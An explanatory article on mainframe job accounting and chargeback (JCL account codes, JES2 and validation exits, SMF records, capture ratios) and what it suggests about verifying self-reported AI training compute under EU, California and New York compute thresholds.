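# Job-level accounting tags for AI training runs: what mainframe chargeback shows about self-declared compute records

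## Mainframe job accounting and the reporting of AI training compute

Job accounting records what each piece of work on a shared computer consumed and who should pay for it. It developed on mainframes, the large central computers on which banks, insurers and governments run their routine processing. The user states an account code, and the operating system measures processor time and other resources. Governments have recently begun to place legal duties on AI developers whose models took more than a set amount of computation to train, and they rely on the developers to count that computation. A mandatory label on each large training job, modelled on the mainframe account code, is one conceivable way to support that count with a record. The record's value would depend on which entries an outsider could trust, a problem mainframe sites have dealt with for decades.

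### Batch jobs and chargeback

A batch job is a unit of work for which the user specifies the programs and data in advance, and which then runs without further input from the user. In a typical case, a payroll office submits the monthly payroll job in the evening, the system holds it in a queue until resources are free, and the output is ready in the morning.

Early computers ran one job at a time, so a site could charge by elapsed time. That stopped being fair once operating systems began switching one processor among many jobs, because a job might be in memory for an hour but use the processor for only two minutes. The operating system therefore had to record each job's usage separately. Mainframes were also expensive, and a department that got machine time free had little reason to economise. With these records, a site could see who was using the machine, judge when it would need a bigger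 one, and bill each department for its share. This internal billing is called chargeback.

On z/OS, IBM's mainframe operating system, users enter accounting information in the JOB statement, the line that opens a job. IBM's *Accounting information parameter* (2014), a page of the z/OS reference manual, describes a field for an account number and any other accounting information the site wants. It lists the field as required "according to installation procedures", so each site decides whether a job may run without it. The z/OS component System Management Facilities (SMF) logs the resources each job used in entries called SMF records. At the end of the month, the site adds up the resource use recorded under each account code and multiplies the totals by its rates.

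Suppose the payroll job uses 600 seconds of processor time, and a clerk has typed the legal department's code by mistake. The SMF record still correctly shows 600 seconds, but the legal department gets the bill.

### Training compute as a legal trigger

Training an AI model means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Training compute is the total amount of that arithmetic, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. The total is different from FLOP per second, which measures speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in the *George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled.

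Suppose an accelerator, the type of chip that does the arithmetic of training, has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. A training job reaches only part of that peak, a share called its utilisation. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 such chips perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second, reaching 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days and 10^26 in a little over nine months. Training that long rarely runs as one job. Chips fail or engineers stop to change a setting, and training then resumes from a saved copy of the weights. Here, a training run means all the jobs, including restarts, that together produce one set of model weights.

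A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law imposes duties on the developer. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives several reasons for using one. Compute correlates with what a model can do. A developer can estimate it before training starts and know it before release, before anyone has tested the finished model. Outsiders such as cloud companies could in principle confirm the figure without seeing proprietary information. And because compute costs money, a high threshold applies to the richest developers and exempts university groups and small firms.

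The case against compute thresholds is that the relationship between training compute and capability changes over time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites research finding that every nine months, better algorithms contribute as much as doubling the training compute would. Models that reach a fixed threshold are therefore increasingly capable, and some that would once have exceeded it now fall below it. Erben and colleagues add that developers now also improve capability outside the classic training phase, for example by using extra computation while the model is answering and training data generated by other models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* calls for using the threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. Erben and colleagues would use it only to pick out the ten to twenty most advanced models, and neither work treats it as a measure of danger.

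Chargeback involves a similar compromise. Installations bill by processor seconds because the system can count them, even though they are a poor guide to a job's value to the organisation.

### The thresholds in December 2026

The European Union has the lowest threshold in force for the most advanced models. Article 51 of its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" when the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. The Act classifies such a model as a general-purpose model "with systemic risk". The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* reproduces the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which leaves this wording unchanged. The article also lets the Commission amend the threshold as technology develops. The provider of a model above the threshold must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and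 reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These obligations have applied since 2 August 2025.

A second, lower European figure helps determine whether a model is "general-purpose", and so whether its provider has the Act's basic duties, such as having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training content. The figure comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July, not from the Act itself. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) compares the draft with the final version and reports that the Commission raised the figure from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP and made it, together with the ability to generate language, or images or video from text, "an indicative criterion". The criterion is not conclusive. Freshfields,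 another law firm, notes that a model for speech transcription alone falls outside the definition however much compute was used to train it, and that a model below the figure may still fall inside if it is broadly competent.

California's threshold for frontier models is ten times the European one for systemic risk. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), approved on 29 September 2025 and now in force, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The European wording does not mention integer operations. The law covers anyone who has started training a model and intends to use that much compute, so a developer has to estimate the total in advance. Its heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenues above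 $500 million.

The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies the definition word for word, including the 10^26 threshold and the rule on fine-tuning. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted frontier-AI legislation, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with the other two states' laws as a regime of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

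The 10^26 figure has an American precedent in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The order also covered computing clusters with fast internal networking that were capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, takes the order as proof that compute-based reporting is administratively workable. That reading is generous, since the order lasted less than fifteen months. Ansari concedes that nobody tested whether such reports would be accurate if a developer wanted to mislead.

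The thresholds may soon change again. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that AB 1, a California bill of 7 December 2026, would lower the state's threshold to 10^25. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious frontier-AI proposals in Congress.

All these regimes rely on the developer's own calculation of training compute. In Europe, the provider works out that its model has crossed or will cross 10^25 operations and tells the Commission. California relies on the developer even more, because its statute requires a public transparency report with items such as release date, languages and intended uses, but no compute figure. A developer that puts its model at 9 × 10^25 has no frontier model under the statute and need not file the calculation anywhere. The statute prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk and the developer's safety framework, but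 not about the operation count. In New York, large developers must file a disclosure statement containing whatever the responsible state office requires, so the office could ask for a compute total, and the developer would face penalties for false information. Ansari, who reviewed the European Act, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary arrangements, found "a reliance on self-reported compute figures" in all three and no independent technical means of checking them.

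### A tag on every training job

In a rough AI equivalent of the mainframe practice, the scheduler, which is the software that assigns accelerators to jobs, would block any training job above a certain size unless it carried a structured tag identifying the developer, model, run and purpose. The system would record which accelerators the job occupied and for how long, and store that record with the tag. Adding up the records for one model and converting them into FLOP would give a total to compare with the legal threshold. The tag has to identify the model as well as the run because California and New York count fine-tuning together with the original training, and the stages may be months apart.

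This idea is an analogy with mainframe accounting, not an existing scheme, and none of the laws above requires a developer to label individual jobs. Two related ideas each supply part of it. Ansari points out that cloud companies already log chip-hours and accelerator types to bill their customers, and rates these records as usable for monitoring today, with the limitation that each provider's records cover only its own services and leave out machines that a developer owns. Ansari also describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which providers would track each customer's accumulated chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of a regulatory threshold, without access to the customer's data or code. As Ansari presents them, both ideas measure each customer's use without tying the hours to a particular model.

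Another California bill of 7 December 2026, SB 27, would require the largest developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power by purpose. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* lists the categories as risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers. The bill would also cap the research share, so how a developer labels its computing could affect whether it complies. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, object that each developer may choose how to measure its operations, and could pick the method and the assignment of chips that make its research share look smallest. They support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors. Independent verification of the reports would not begin until October 2028, eighteen months after the cap.

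The weakness they describe arises because a compute report mixes declared, measured and derived entries. Someone types in the developer's name, the model, the run and the purpose, so the accuracy of these declared entries depends on that person's care and honesty. The number of accelerators and the hours are measured, and errors in them come from gaps in the metering or from tampering. The FLOP total is derived by selecting the measured readings that carry a certain declared label and multiplying them by an assumed speed.

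A training run on the cluster of 10,000 accelerators from the earlier calculation might consist of thirty one-day jobs. Each job logs 240,000 accelerator-hours, and at 40 per cent utilisation the thirty jobs total 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the European threshold. If the developer tags two of the jobs with the name of a different model, the total drops to 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP and the presumption no longer applies, although every meter reading is correct. An honest disagreement about utilisation can have the same effect, since assuming 35 per cent gives a total of 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP even when all thirty jobs are tagged correctly.

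Under chargeback, a department billed for somebody else's job has a reason to protest, and its protest exposes the false code. A training tag would lack this check, because nobody gets a wrong bill when a developer books hours to the wrong one of its own models. The closer mainframe parallel is probably the sub-capacity report, a monthly usage statement that customers generate from their own SMF records and send to IBM, which bases software charges on it. As with a compute threshold, the party that keeps the records gains from a low figure.

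## How a mainframe job receives its account code and what is checked

A person types the account code for a mainframe job, or a program fills it in. The site can check the code at several points before the job starts, and can change it at some of them.

### Reading a JOB statement

A z/OS batch job is a file of statements in Job Control Language (JCL), which name the programs to run and the data they use. The JOB statement comes first. IBM's *Examples of the accounting information parameter* (2014) includes this one:

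`//JOB45  JOB  (CFH1,2G14,15,,,,2)`

JOB45 is the job's name. The parentheses enclose the accounting information, in which each value has a fixed position. CFH1 is the programmer's accounting number and the only value that identifies who should pay. 2G14 is the programmer's room, and 15 is the estimated running time in minutes. The next three positions are empty, so the system uses its default values for the number of printed lines, the number of punched cards and the paper form. The 2 is the number of copies of the output.

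This layout belongs to JES2, the part of z/OS that takes in jobs, queues them and prints their output. According to IBM's *z/OS MVS JCL Reference*, JCL itself accepts up to 143 characters of accounting information in any format the site chooses, and a site that requires this information may also require the programmer's name.

Sites that bill in detail need more than a four-character number. IBM's *CIMS Mainframe Data Collector and Chargeback System User Guide*, the manual for a chargeback product, suggests a sixteen-character code that begins with the units being billed, from largest to smallest: one character for the company or division, two for the department, two for the group, four for the cost centre and four for the user. A status character and a two-character run code follow. The run code records whether the job is production work, a test, a rerun or maintenance, and is probably the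 closest mainframe counterpart to the purpose entry in a training tag. Its accuracy depends entirely on what the user declares, since a test and a production run of the same program can use exactly the same processor time.

### The JES2 scan

When the payroll office submits its monthly job, JES2 reads the JOB statement and handles the account field according to a setting. According to IBM's *$T JOBDEF*, JES2 can ignore the field, treat it as optional, or require it and its first two values, which in JES2's own layout are the accounting number and the room. An operator can change the setting while the system is running, but only for one system at a time, so a site with several linked mainframes could require the field on one and ignore it on another.

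Where JES2 scans the accounting field, it checks only the format. According to IBM's *Scanning the JOB statement accounting field* (2014), the field is valid "if its format matches the format specified for JES2". An accounting number can be any one to four letters or digits, so ZZZZ passes even if no department has that number. If the field fails, the site can either ignore the invalid values or end the job, according to IBM's *z/OS MVS JCL Reference*. Some tools that programmers use to check jobs before submitting them are no stricter. The sample account table in Broadcom's *The JOBACTG CSECT* tests the type of characters and whether the length is between 0 and 140.

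A site that wants a better test has to program it using z/OS installation exits, which are points where the system calls a routine the site has written. JES2 calls one of them, Exit 53, just before its standard scan. IBM's *z/OS JES2 Installation Exits* explains that the site's routine can alter the account field before JES2 scans it, or tell JES2 to skip the scan. If JES2 skips the scan, it cannot cancel a job for an invalid account field, even when the setting is "required". An auditor who looked only at the setting would therefore wrongly conclude that JES2 cancels such jobs.

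Other JES2 exits can rewrite the code. IBM's *Related exits* (2014) recommends Exit 2 for altering or supplying accounting information when JES2 first scans the JOB statement. According to IBM, a routine at Exit 52 can edit the statement's text or JES2's working copy of it. An edit to the text appears in the job's listing, while an edit to the working copy changes how JES2 treats the job but not the listing.

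### The validation exits

The system next converts the JCL into an internal form, and during this step it calls the job validation exit, IEFUJV. According to IBM's *z/OS MVS Installation Exits* (2015), the site's routine for this exit is called once for each 80-character line of JCL, so it has to find the account field itself. It can compare the code with a list and cancel the job if there is no match. It can also edit the statement, though it may not add new ones, and it can switch the requirement for an account number on or off. It cannot check a code supplied through a JCL symbol, a placeholder that the system replaces with a value, because it receives only the placeholder.

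IBM's sample routine for IEFUJV uses characters from the account number to look up the memory, priority and running time a job may request. It cancels the job if a request is outside the permitted values. This gives users a motive for misdeclaration unrelated to billing, because someone whose own code has tight limits could get a job accepted by entering a code with looser limits.

The job then waits in a queue until the system selects it to run and calls the job initiation exit, IEFUJI. The accounting information is now in a formatted list, which IBM says makes IEFUJI easier to use than IEFUJV for processing account numbers. The exit routine also receives the programmer's name, the job's priority and the name of the subsystem that handles the job. The routine can cancel the job, but IBM lists its uses as validating and recording information, not changing the code. A related exit, IEFUSI,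 does the same work before each step of a job, because each step can have its own account code.

If the site's routine at IEFUJV or IEFUJI crashes, the system lets the job continue. This is sensible for a bank, since a late payroll run does more harm than a charge to the wrong department. A reporting law would probably need the opposite rule, that a large training job cannot start until the check has run successfully. The site also decides whether each exit's routine applies to all work or only to work from particular subsystems, such as JES2 batch jobs.

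z/OS calls the user account validation exit, IEFUAV, for processes created under z/OS UNIX and for transaction programs, which handle requests from other programs. It does not call IEFUAV for ordinary batch jobs such as payroll. A transaction program's accounting information comes from the user's security profile, so nobody types a code for each piece of work. The site's IEFUAV routine would typically check that the account number is present, has the right length and is on a list of valid numbers. The routine then signals the system to continue or cancel, and can add a message of up to 80 characters to the job log.

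IEFUAV can also run for programs that serve one user after another without restarting. If the program's profile specifies this, z/OS calls the exit each time the program starts a new transaction and passes it the accounting information from the profile of that transaction's user.

### Tying a code to a user

Security software can stop one department from using another's account code by recording which users may use each code. A list of valid codes alone cannot do this. In an example from IBM's *Authorization checking for protected TSO resources* (2014), a user named SMITH requests account number 12345 when logging on to TSO, the interactive environment of z/OS. RACF, IBM's security product, grants the request only if SMITH has authority to use that number. Top Secret, a competing product, works similarly. According to Broadcom's *ACCTNUM RDT Definition In CA Top Secret*, every account number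 must have an owner, each user needs permission to use it, and TSO prompts the user for another number if the check fails.

Both descriptions concern logging on to TSO, not the JOB statement of a batch job. For batch work, a site would normally have to build the comparison into its own exit routine. CA's *Best Practices Guide*, published in 2012 for a chargeback product, also treats the two separately. It says accounting standards must be enforceable, and recommends exits that check the JOB statement for batch jobs and predetermined account codes for TSO users. It also advises sites to assign the codes and start enforcing them before introducing chargeback, and warns that this can take a long time where no standards exist.

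### Codes that nobody chose for the job

Many wrong codes come from defaults rather than dishonesty. IBM notes that TSO profiles contain a default account number, so someone who works on two projects and never changes it will charge everything to one of them. JES3, an alternative to JES2, has a default that applies when an operator omits the accounting parameter from a certain command. IBM's *ACCOUNT (Job Accounting)* (2014) describes how a site can set this default and gives (0,0,0,0) as the value if the site does not.

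z/OSMF, a management tool for z/OS, starts TSO sessions under an account number whose default is IZUACCT. Broadcom's *zOSMF setup for TSO ACCOUNT Code in ACF2* explains that the security product ACF2 must have a rule allowing the number, and gives an example rule that allows it for every user. If a site keeps the default and follows the example, each of these sessions has an authorised code, but the code doesn't identify which department the work was for.

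Copying is another likely source of error. JCL is plain text, and the easy way to write a new job is to copy an old one that works. The old account code comes with it. Since the code is real and the programmer may well have permission to use it, none of the checks would catch the mistake. Nobody seems to have published how often this happens.

Software can also replace a code after the user has entered it. HCL's *Sending worker job account* documents an option to replace the account text in jobs that a build tool submits to z/OS from other computers. The tool cuts the new text to 50 characters and does not check that it is valid JCL. When a job moves between linked mainframe sites, JES2 may also translate its account number, using the lookup tables described in IBM's *NETACCT*. An error in a table entry would give the wrong account number to every job that used it.

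Accounting software may then lose part of a correct code. Broadcom's *Account Codes in z/OS JOB Statements* describes a product that keeps at most 48 bytes of the accounting data, removes the commas and closes up any gaps, so that (1234,X,Z) becomes 1234XZ. An entry with an empty field before X would produce the same string, although X would be in a different position and might mean something else. IBM's example would become CFH12G14152, and a reader could no longer tell whether the job was estimated at 15 minutes and two copies, or 1 minute and 52 copies. Broadcom's *Global Account Code Exit Routine (ACCTRTE)* describes another product, which carries the first five account fields at 20 characters each. It will merge two projects whose codes differ only in the twenty-first character.

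Shared services are harder to code because there may be no single correct code. A database system, for example, can run for weeks and do work for every department. Such a service usually runs as a started task, which an operator or the system launches with a command. IBM warns sites not to require an account number on a started task's JOB statement because there is no way to put one there, although one can go on the statement for an individual step. All the service's processor time may therefore be recorded under one code, or none.

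Chargeback products offer two remedies. The IBM manual for CIMS describes programs that read the usage logs of database and transaction systems so that the site can charge for individual transactions. According to the manual, these transactions should follow the same code scheme as batch jobs. Other programs it describes use a table to divide one application's charges among several accounts. The table is quicker to set up, but the accuracy of the shares depends on the site's assumptions about who uses the application.

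A long-running service can also keep an account code after it has become outdated. The product in Broadcom's description of the ACCTRTE routine determines a task's account code when it first detects the task, then reuses that code. If the company reorganises and the site updates its rules, tasks that are already running keep their old codes until the system restarts or someone rebuilds the file that stores them. A training run that lasts for months could have the same problem if its tag is fixed at the start and the developer later renames the model or merges two projects.

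### A valid code and a true one

In the earlier example, a clerk put the legal department's code on the payroll job. JES2 would accept the code because it has the right format, and routines at IEFUJV and IEFUJI would find it on the list of valid codes. Only a check on the user's permissions could catch the error, and it would stop the job only if the clerk had no authority to charge the legal department. If the clerk supports both departments and can charge either, the job would pass every check and the legal department would pay for the payroll job.

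Validation can confirm that an account code exists and that the user may use it, but not that the work belongs to the project the code names, because neither the JOB statement nor any list the site keeps records that fact. The same limit would apply to a training tag. Software could confirm that the model name is on a register and that the engineer works on that model, but engineers at an AI developer may work on several models, so a run tagged with the wrong one could still pass. The developer would also assign the permissions. The organisation that writes a mainframe's exit routines wants accurate bills, whereas a developer close to a compute threshold might prefer a check that lets errors through.

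One way to reduce the problem is to have people declare less. Broadcom's sample accounting routine takes the division and department from the JOB statement but the user's identity from the security system. A user could still enter a false department code, but the record would also contain the user ID under which the job ran, so a reviewer could ask why a payroll clerk's job was charged to the legal department.

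The sample routine first assigns every job to an overhead account, which holds costs that no department has accepted. It replaces that account only if it finds a valid code, so jobs without one stay in overhead. The site can then list those jobs and look for the cause of each failure.

A job with a valid code for the wrong account never reaches the overhead account, so somebody has to notice the error on a bill. Georgia Technology Authority's *Agency Best Practices to Manage Mainframe Consumption* tells state agencies to compare each monthly invoice with a detailed report that lists the cost centre, job name, user ID, units and amount charged. An agency that finds a discrepancy should first rule out a timing difference, since some services stay on the bill for almost two months after a request to end them. It should then file a dispute. The job name and user ID let the agency recognise work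 that is not its own, even when the job carries its account code.

No published audit or practitioner account seems to give the share of mainframe jobs with missing or invalid codes, or the share of charges that ends up in overhead or suspense accounts. Individual sites could calculate the overhead share from their own records, but it would understate the error because a job charged to the wrong department under a valid code counts as correctly coded.

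## What the mainframe records by itself, what it misses and whether records can be altered

z/OS measures a job's resource use regardless of its account code, and SMF stores the measurements in records with numbered types. Type 30 covers individual pieces of work and is the main source for job accounting. Types 70 and 72 hold totals for the machine and for large groups of work, which a site can compare with the type 30 records to find resource use missing from them.

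### The type 30 record

z/OS runs every batch job, interactive session and started task in an address space, a separate region of memory, and keeps its measurements by address space. A job consists of one or more steps, each of which runs one program. According to IBM's *Record Type 30 (1E)*, SMF writes several records over the life of a job, each with a subtype number. Subtype 1 marks the start and contains no resource data. Subtype 4 gives the totals for a step when it ends, and subtype 5 gives the totals for the job.

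A site can also turn on interval accounting. SMF then writes a subtype 2 record at the end of each interval, which is normally 15, 30 or 60 minutes long according to Broadcom's *Batch SMF Record Descriptions*. When a step ends partway through an interval, a subtype 3 record covers the remainder. Interval records matter most for work that runs for weeks, because otherwise its usage would be recorded only when it stopped. A long training job would need them for the same reason.

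Suppose the payroll job has two steps, starts at 22:10 and uses 600 seconds of processor time on a system whose intervals end on the hour and half hour. Leaving aside the time needed to start the steps, SMF would write seven records:

| Time | Subtype | Covers | Processor seconds | Source of account code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22:10 | 1 | Job start | none | JOB statement |
| 22:30 | 2 | First step, 22:10 to 22:30 | 300 | EXEC statement |
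| 22:40 | 3 | First step, 22:30 to 22:40 | 150 | EXEC statement |
| 22:40 | 4 | Whole first step | 450 | EXEC statement |
| 22:55 | 3 | Second step, 22:40 to 22:55 | 150 | EXEC statement |
| 22:55 | 4 | Whole second step | 150 | EXEC statement |
| 22:55 | 5 | Whole job | 600 | JOB statement |

The processor times add up to 1,800 seconds, three times the true figure, because the same work appears in the interval records, the step records and the job record. Billing software has to count only one of these levels.

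The last column shows how SMF attaches the declared code to the measurements. SMF copies the code on the JOB statement only into the job's first and last records. The step and interval records take theirs from the EXEC statement, the line of JCL that starts a step, so they have no code if the user typed one only on the JOB statement. Billing software must then match them to the job using the identifying fields IBM lists, which include the job name and the date and time the system read the JOB statement. A correct charge therefore depends on correct matching as well as a correct code.

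Type 30 records also contain start and end times, the user ID, the program name and how each step ended. For each data set a step used, they give the device type, the number of input and output operations and how long the device was connected. A reviewer who doubts an account code can use these details to judge what kind of work the job did.

Some system address spaces start in an abbreviated way, and SMF writes subtype 6 records for them. Each record gives cumulative usage since the address space started, so software has to subtract the previous record's total to find the usage for one interval. Several identifying fields in these records, including the program name, may be blank.

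### One job, many processor times

In *The many CPU fields of SMF*, Watson (2012) counted more than fifty processor measurements in the type 30 record and more than twenty in type 72. Many are components of others, so adding them all would count some work twice.

There are so many fields partly because a mainframe has more than one kind of processor. Besides standard processors, a site can buy cheaper specialty processors, which IBM sells under names such as zIIP and restricts to certain kinds of work. Separate fields record the time a job spent on each kind of processor, and the time that work eligible for a specialty processor spent on a standard one instead. Other fields cover the work of starting the job, handling input and output, or running part of it on another system. Watson (2013) lists fields measured in hundredths of a second, milliseconds, microseconds and several more unusual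 units, including one of 1,024 microseconds.

IBM warns that processor time "is not expected to be constant" between runs of the same job step. One reason is that when the specialty processors are busy, z/OS may send eligible work to a standard processor, and the time then appears in a different field. A site that values repeatable figures over speed can change a setting to prevent this.

Moving a job to a different machine changes the figure much more. A processor second is one second on the clock, so in theory a job that needs one second on one machine needs half a second on a machine twice as fast. A site that charged the same rate per second on both would bill a department using the slower machine twice as much for the same work. Normalisation corrects for this by converting processor times to the speed of one reference machine.

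z/OS has a unit for the purpose, the service unit, which represents a fixed amount of processing and takes less time on a faster machine. Type 30 records contain service units as well as seconds, and IBM gives a formula for converting between them:

processor time in microseconds = (service units × 10 ÷ C) × (S ÷ 16)

C is ten times a weight the site has set, and S is the length of one service unit on that machine, in sixteenths of a microsecond. With a weight of one, C is 10 and the first bracket equals the number of service units.

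Watson compares two versions of an IBM mainframe, the 2817-501 and the 2817-701, each with one standard processor. IBM rates the first at 30,888 service units per second and the second at 61,776. If the payroll job uses 600 seconds on the slower machine, it consumes about 18.5 million service units. The same work takes 300 seconds on the faster one.

Other published ratings give slightly different answers. The slower machine is rated at 588 MIPS (millions of instructions per second) and the faster at 1,202, a ratio of 2.04, which puts the job at 294 seconds. IBM's benchmark ratios for the two machines, 1.05 and 2.15, put it at 293. Watson reports that most sites use one of these three methods. The choice of method changes the payroll charge by about two per cent for the same measurements. Developers who train on two generations of accelerator face a similar choice, because the two chips do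 different amounts of arithmetic in an hour.

Normalisation can be necessary even within one machine. IBM sells some models whose standard processors run below full speed while their specialty processors run at full speed. In Watson's example, a job spends 100 seconds on a standard processor rated at 300 MIPS and 15 seconds on a specialty processor rated at 600 MIPS. The raw total is 115 seconds, but the 15 seconds on the faster processor equal 30 on the slower one, so the normalised total is 130. SMF records supply the conversion factor for the specialty processors, and Watson considers the normalised total the most consistent basis for charging.

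### What the type 30 record misses

LongEx Mainframe Quarterly's *Five Issues With SMF30* (2023), by the consultant David Stephens, describes several gaps that affect bills. The first is that SMF measures the processor time of the initiator, the part of z/OS that starts jobs and steps, only at the end of a step and leaves it out of the interval records. This time is usually only about a tenth of a second. But one of Stephens's clients ran short jobs with many steps hundreds of times an hour, and the initiator used more processor time than the jobs' own programs. A bill based on interval records would have missed more than half of the cost.

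Rounding can also lose time. The main processor-time field counts in hundredths of a second, so a job that uses 0.009 seconds appears to have used none. If the job runs 1,000 times an hour, nine seconds are missing from that field every hour. The service-unit formula recovers them because a service unit is much shorter, about 32 microseconds on the slower of Watson's two machines.

A few address spaces have no interval records. Stephens names the master address space, which belongs to the core of the operating system, and up to three others at sites that use HyperSwap, a feature that switches to a second copy of the disks after a failure. No department submitted this work, so leaving it out hardly affects individual bills, but the interval records add up to less than the machine's true total.

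z/OS can also record time against the wrong address space, at least from the point of view of someone asking where the work ran. An enclave is a unit of work that may run in several address spaces, such as a database request made by another program. z/OS charges all of its processor time to the address space that owns it. If an enclave uses ten seconds in its owner's address space and ten in another, the owner's record shows 20 seconds and the other's shows none. This is usually what a billing department wants, since the owner asked for the work. When the second address space is on a different system, the first system's type 30 records include ten seconds that its own processors never supplied. Watson notes that the second system records work sent to it in type 97, so a site can correct for the difference.

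If the machine fails while a job is running, the job-end record may be missing, according to the manual for JARS, a job accounting product from Broadcom. JARS normally takes the account code from that record. If it is missing, JARS uses the code in the job-start record. If the job-start record and the record written when the job leaves the system are missing too, the accounting fields stay blank. With interval accounting, only the usage since the last completed interval can be lost in a crash.

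Even a complete job-end record can be misleading if the job was restarted. z/OS lets an operator evict a running job, which can resume later. The main processor-time fields in the job-end record then cover all the steps, but most of the other totals cover only the steps that ran after the job resumed. A training run with many restarts would need a clear rule about which segments each total covers, because a reader could easily mistake the last segment's total for the whole run's.

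Most of these faults make recorded use too low, and all of them can occur without dishonesty. A site that knows about them can choose records and fields that avoid the worst ones, but it still needs a way to tell how much use went unrecorded.

### The capture ratio

IBM's Resource Measurement Facility (RMF) produces the totals for that comparison. Its type 70 records show how busy each processor was, regardless of who was using it. Its type 72 records divide processor time among service classes, which are groups of work that the site has given the same performance goals. A large mainframe usually runs several copies of z/OS in separate partitions, and the comparison applies to one partition at a time.

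Part of a partition's processor time goes on running the operating system itself, for example deciding which job to run next, and z/OS does not assign that part to any job. The capture ratio expresses how much it does assign:

capture ratio = processor time charged to identified work ÷ total processor time used by the partition

IBM's *Calculating the Capture Ratio* divides the processor time in type 72 records by the processor time in type 70 records. Watson's example covers half an hour on a system with 17 active standard processors. The type 70 record shows the equivalent of 11.68 fully busy processors, and type 72 accounts for 10.79 of them, so the capture ratio is 92.4 per cent. The difference over the half-hour is about 1,600 processor seconds not linked to any identified work, or the processor time of more than two and a half payroll jobs. The specialty processors on the same system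 had ratios of 93.8 per cent.

IBM's *Calculate capture ratio using RMF* describes a ratio above 88 per cent as generally healthy. The ratio for a particular kind of work can be well below the system average. An old issue of Watson's newsletter on Planet Mainframe warned that many sites had much lower ratios for batch work than they assumed. These sites were charging for less processor time than their jobs used, and the newsletter suggested adjusting the rates.

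A site that wants departments to pay for the uncaptured time has to decide who caused it. A Broadcom manual treats this as an equation in which each kind of work has its own multiplier:

total time = m₁ × interactive time + m₂ × batch time + m₃ × database time + … + b

The constant b stands for time that does not vary with any of them. If the multiplier for batch were 1.1, the payroll job's 600 measured seconds would become 660 on the bill. The extra 60 seconds are an estimate that depends on the mix of work, the hardware and the operating system release, but the bill may show only the total.

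### Reconciling the records

Reconciliation uses the same totals to check whether any job records are missing. A site adds up the type 30 records for a period, using only one level, and compares the sum with the captured time in type 72. It then compares type 72 with the machine total in type 70. The first difference reflects missing or incomplete job records, and the second is mostly the operating system's overhead.

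The figures rarely match exactly, even when nothing is wrong. Watson gives several reasons. RMF leaves out initiator time, whereas type 30 step records include it. Times recorded in hundredths of a second are too coarse for small jobs. The two sets of records may cover slightly different periods unless the site synchronises them. The machine total can also differ slightly within one report. In Watson's example, two parts of the type 70 report list the same partition's use as 1,168 and 1,162 per cent of a processor.

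Sites therefore look for changes from the normal difference. IBM's *CPU*, a page about a capacity report, says a notable rise or fall in the capture ratio can reveal a system problem, and recommends watching the ratio closely after a hardware change or software upgrade.

A fixed limit would be much less sensitive. Suppose the type 30 records for Watson's half-hour add up to the captured time, about 19,420 seconds, and someone then deletes the payroll job's 600 seconds. The remaining records still cover 89.5 per cent of the machine total, above IBM's 88 per cent mark. Comparing them with the type 72 totals is more sensitive, because z/OS compiles those totals separately from the job records. The comparison would show a new shortfall of about three per cent, which a site could notice if the difference was normally small and steady.

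If the developer removed the records of two jobs from the training run of thirty one-day jobs described earlier, 6.7 per cent of the run's accelerator-hours would disappear, less than the 7.6 per cent that was uncaptured on Watson's system. A training cluster should reconcile more closely than a mainframe, since a large job normally has its accelerators to itself. But if the developer instead tagged the two jobs with another model's name, reconciliation would not reveal the change, because the total hours would stay the same.

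### The 75-cent error

The best-known case of an accounting discrepancy exposing misconduct comes from a laboratory whose computers ran Unix, not z/OS. In August 1986, a computer at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California reported an accounting error. *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) explains that the laboratory's accounting program could not balance its books because someone had created an account without a billing address. *U.S. Astronomer Snared Spy Ring*, a Los Angeles Times article published after the arrests in 1989, puts the discrepancy at 75 cents. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer then working at the laboratory, told the newspaper that a $1,000 error would not have interested him, but a tiny one seemed worth investigating.

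The laboratory deleted the account, but then detected someone with a system manager's privileges trying to modify the accounting records. Stoll and his colleagues let the intruder continue and spent almost a year tracing the connections, eventually to West Germany. Over ten months, they watched the intruder attack about 450 computers, many of them military, and get into more than 30.

Stoll could see a 75-cent error because the books were supposed to balance. An error that small would go unnoticed on a mainframe that normally leaves eight per cent of its processor time uncaptured. The intruder had also been careless, since someone who understood the laboratory's billing could have added the account with a plausible address, and the books might well have balanced.

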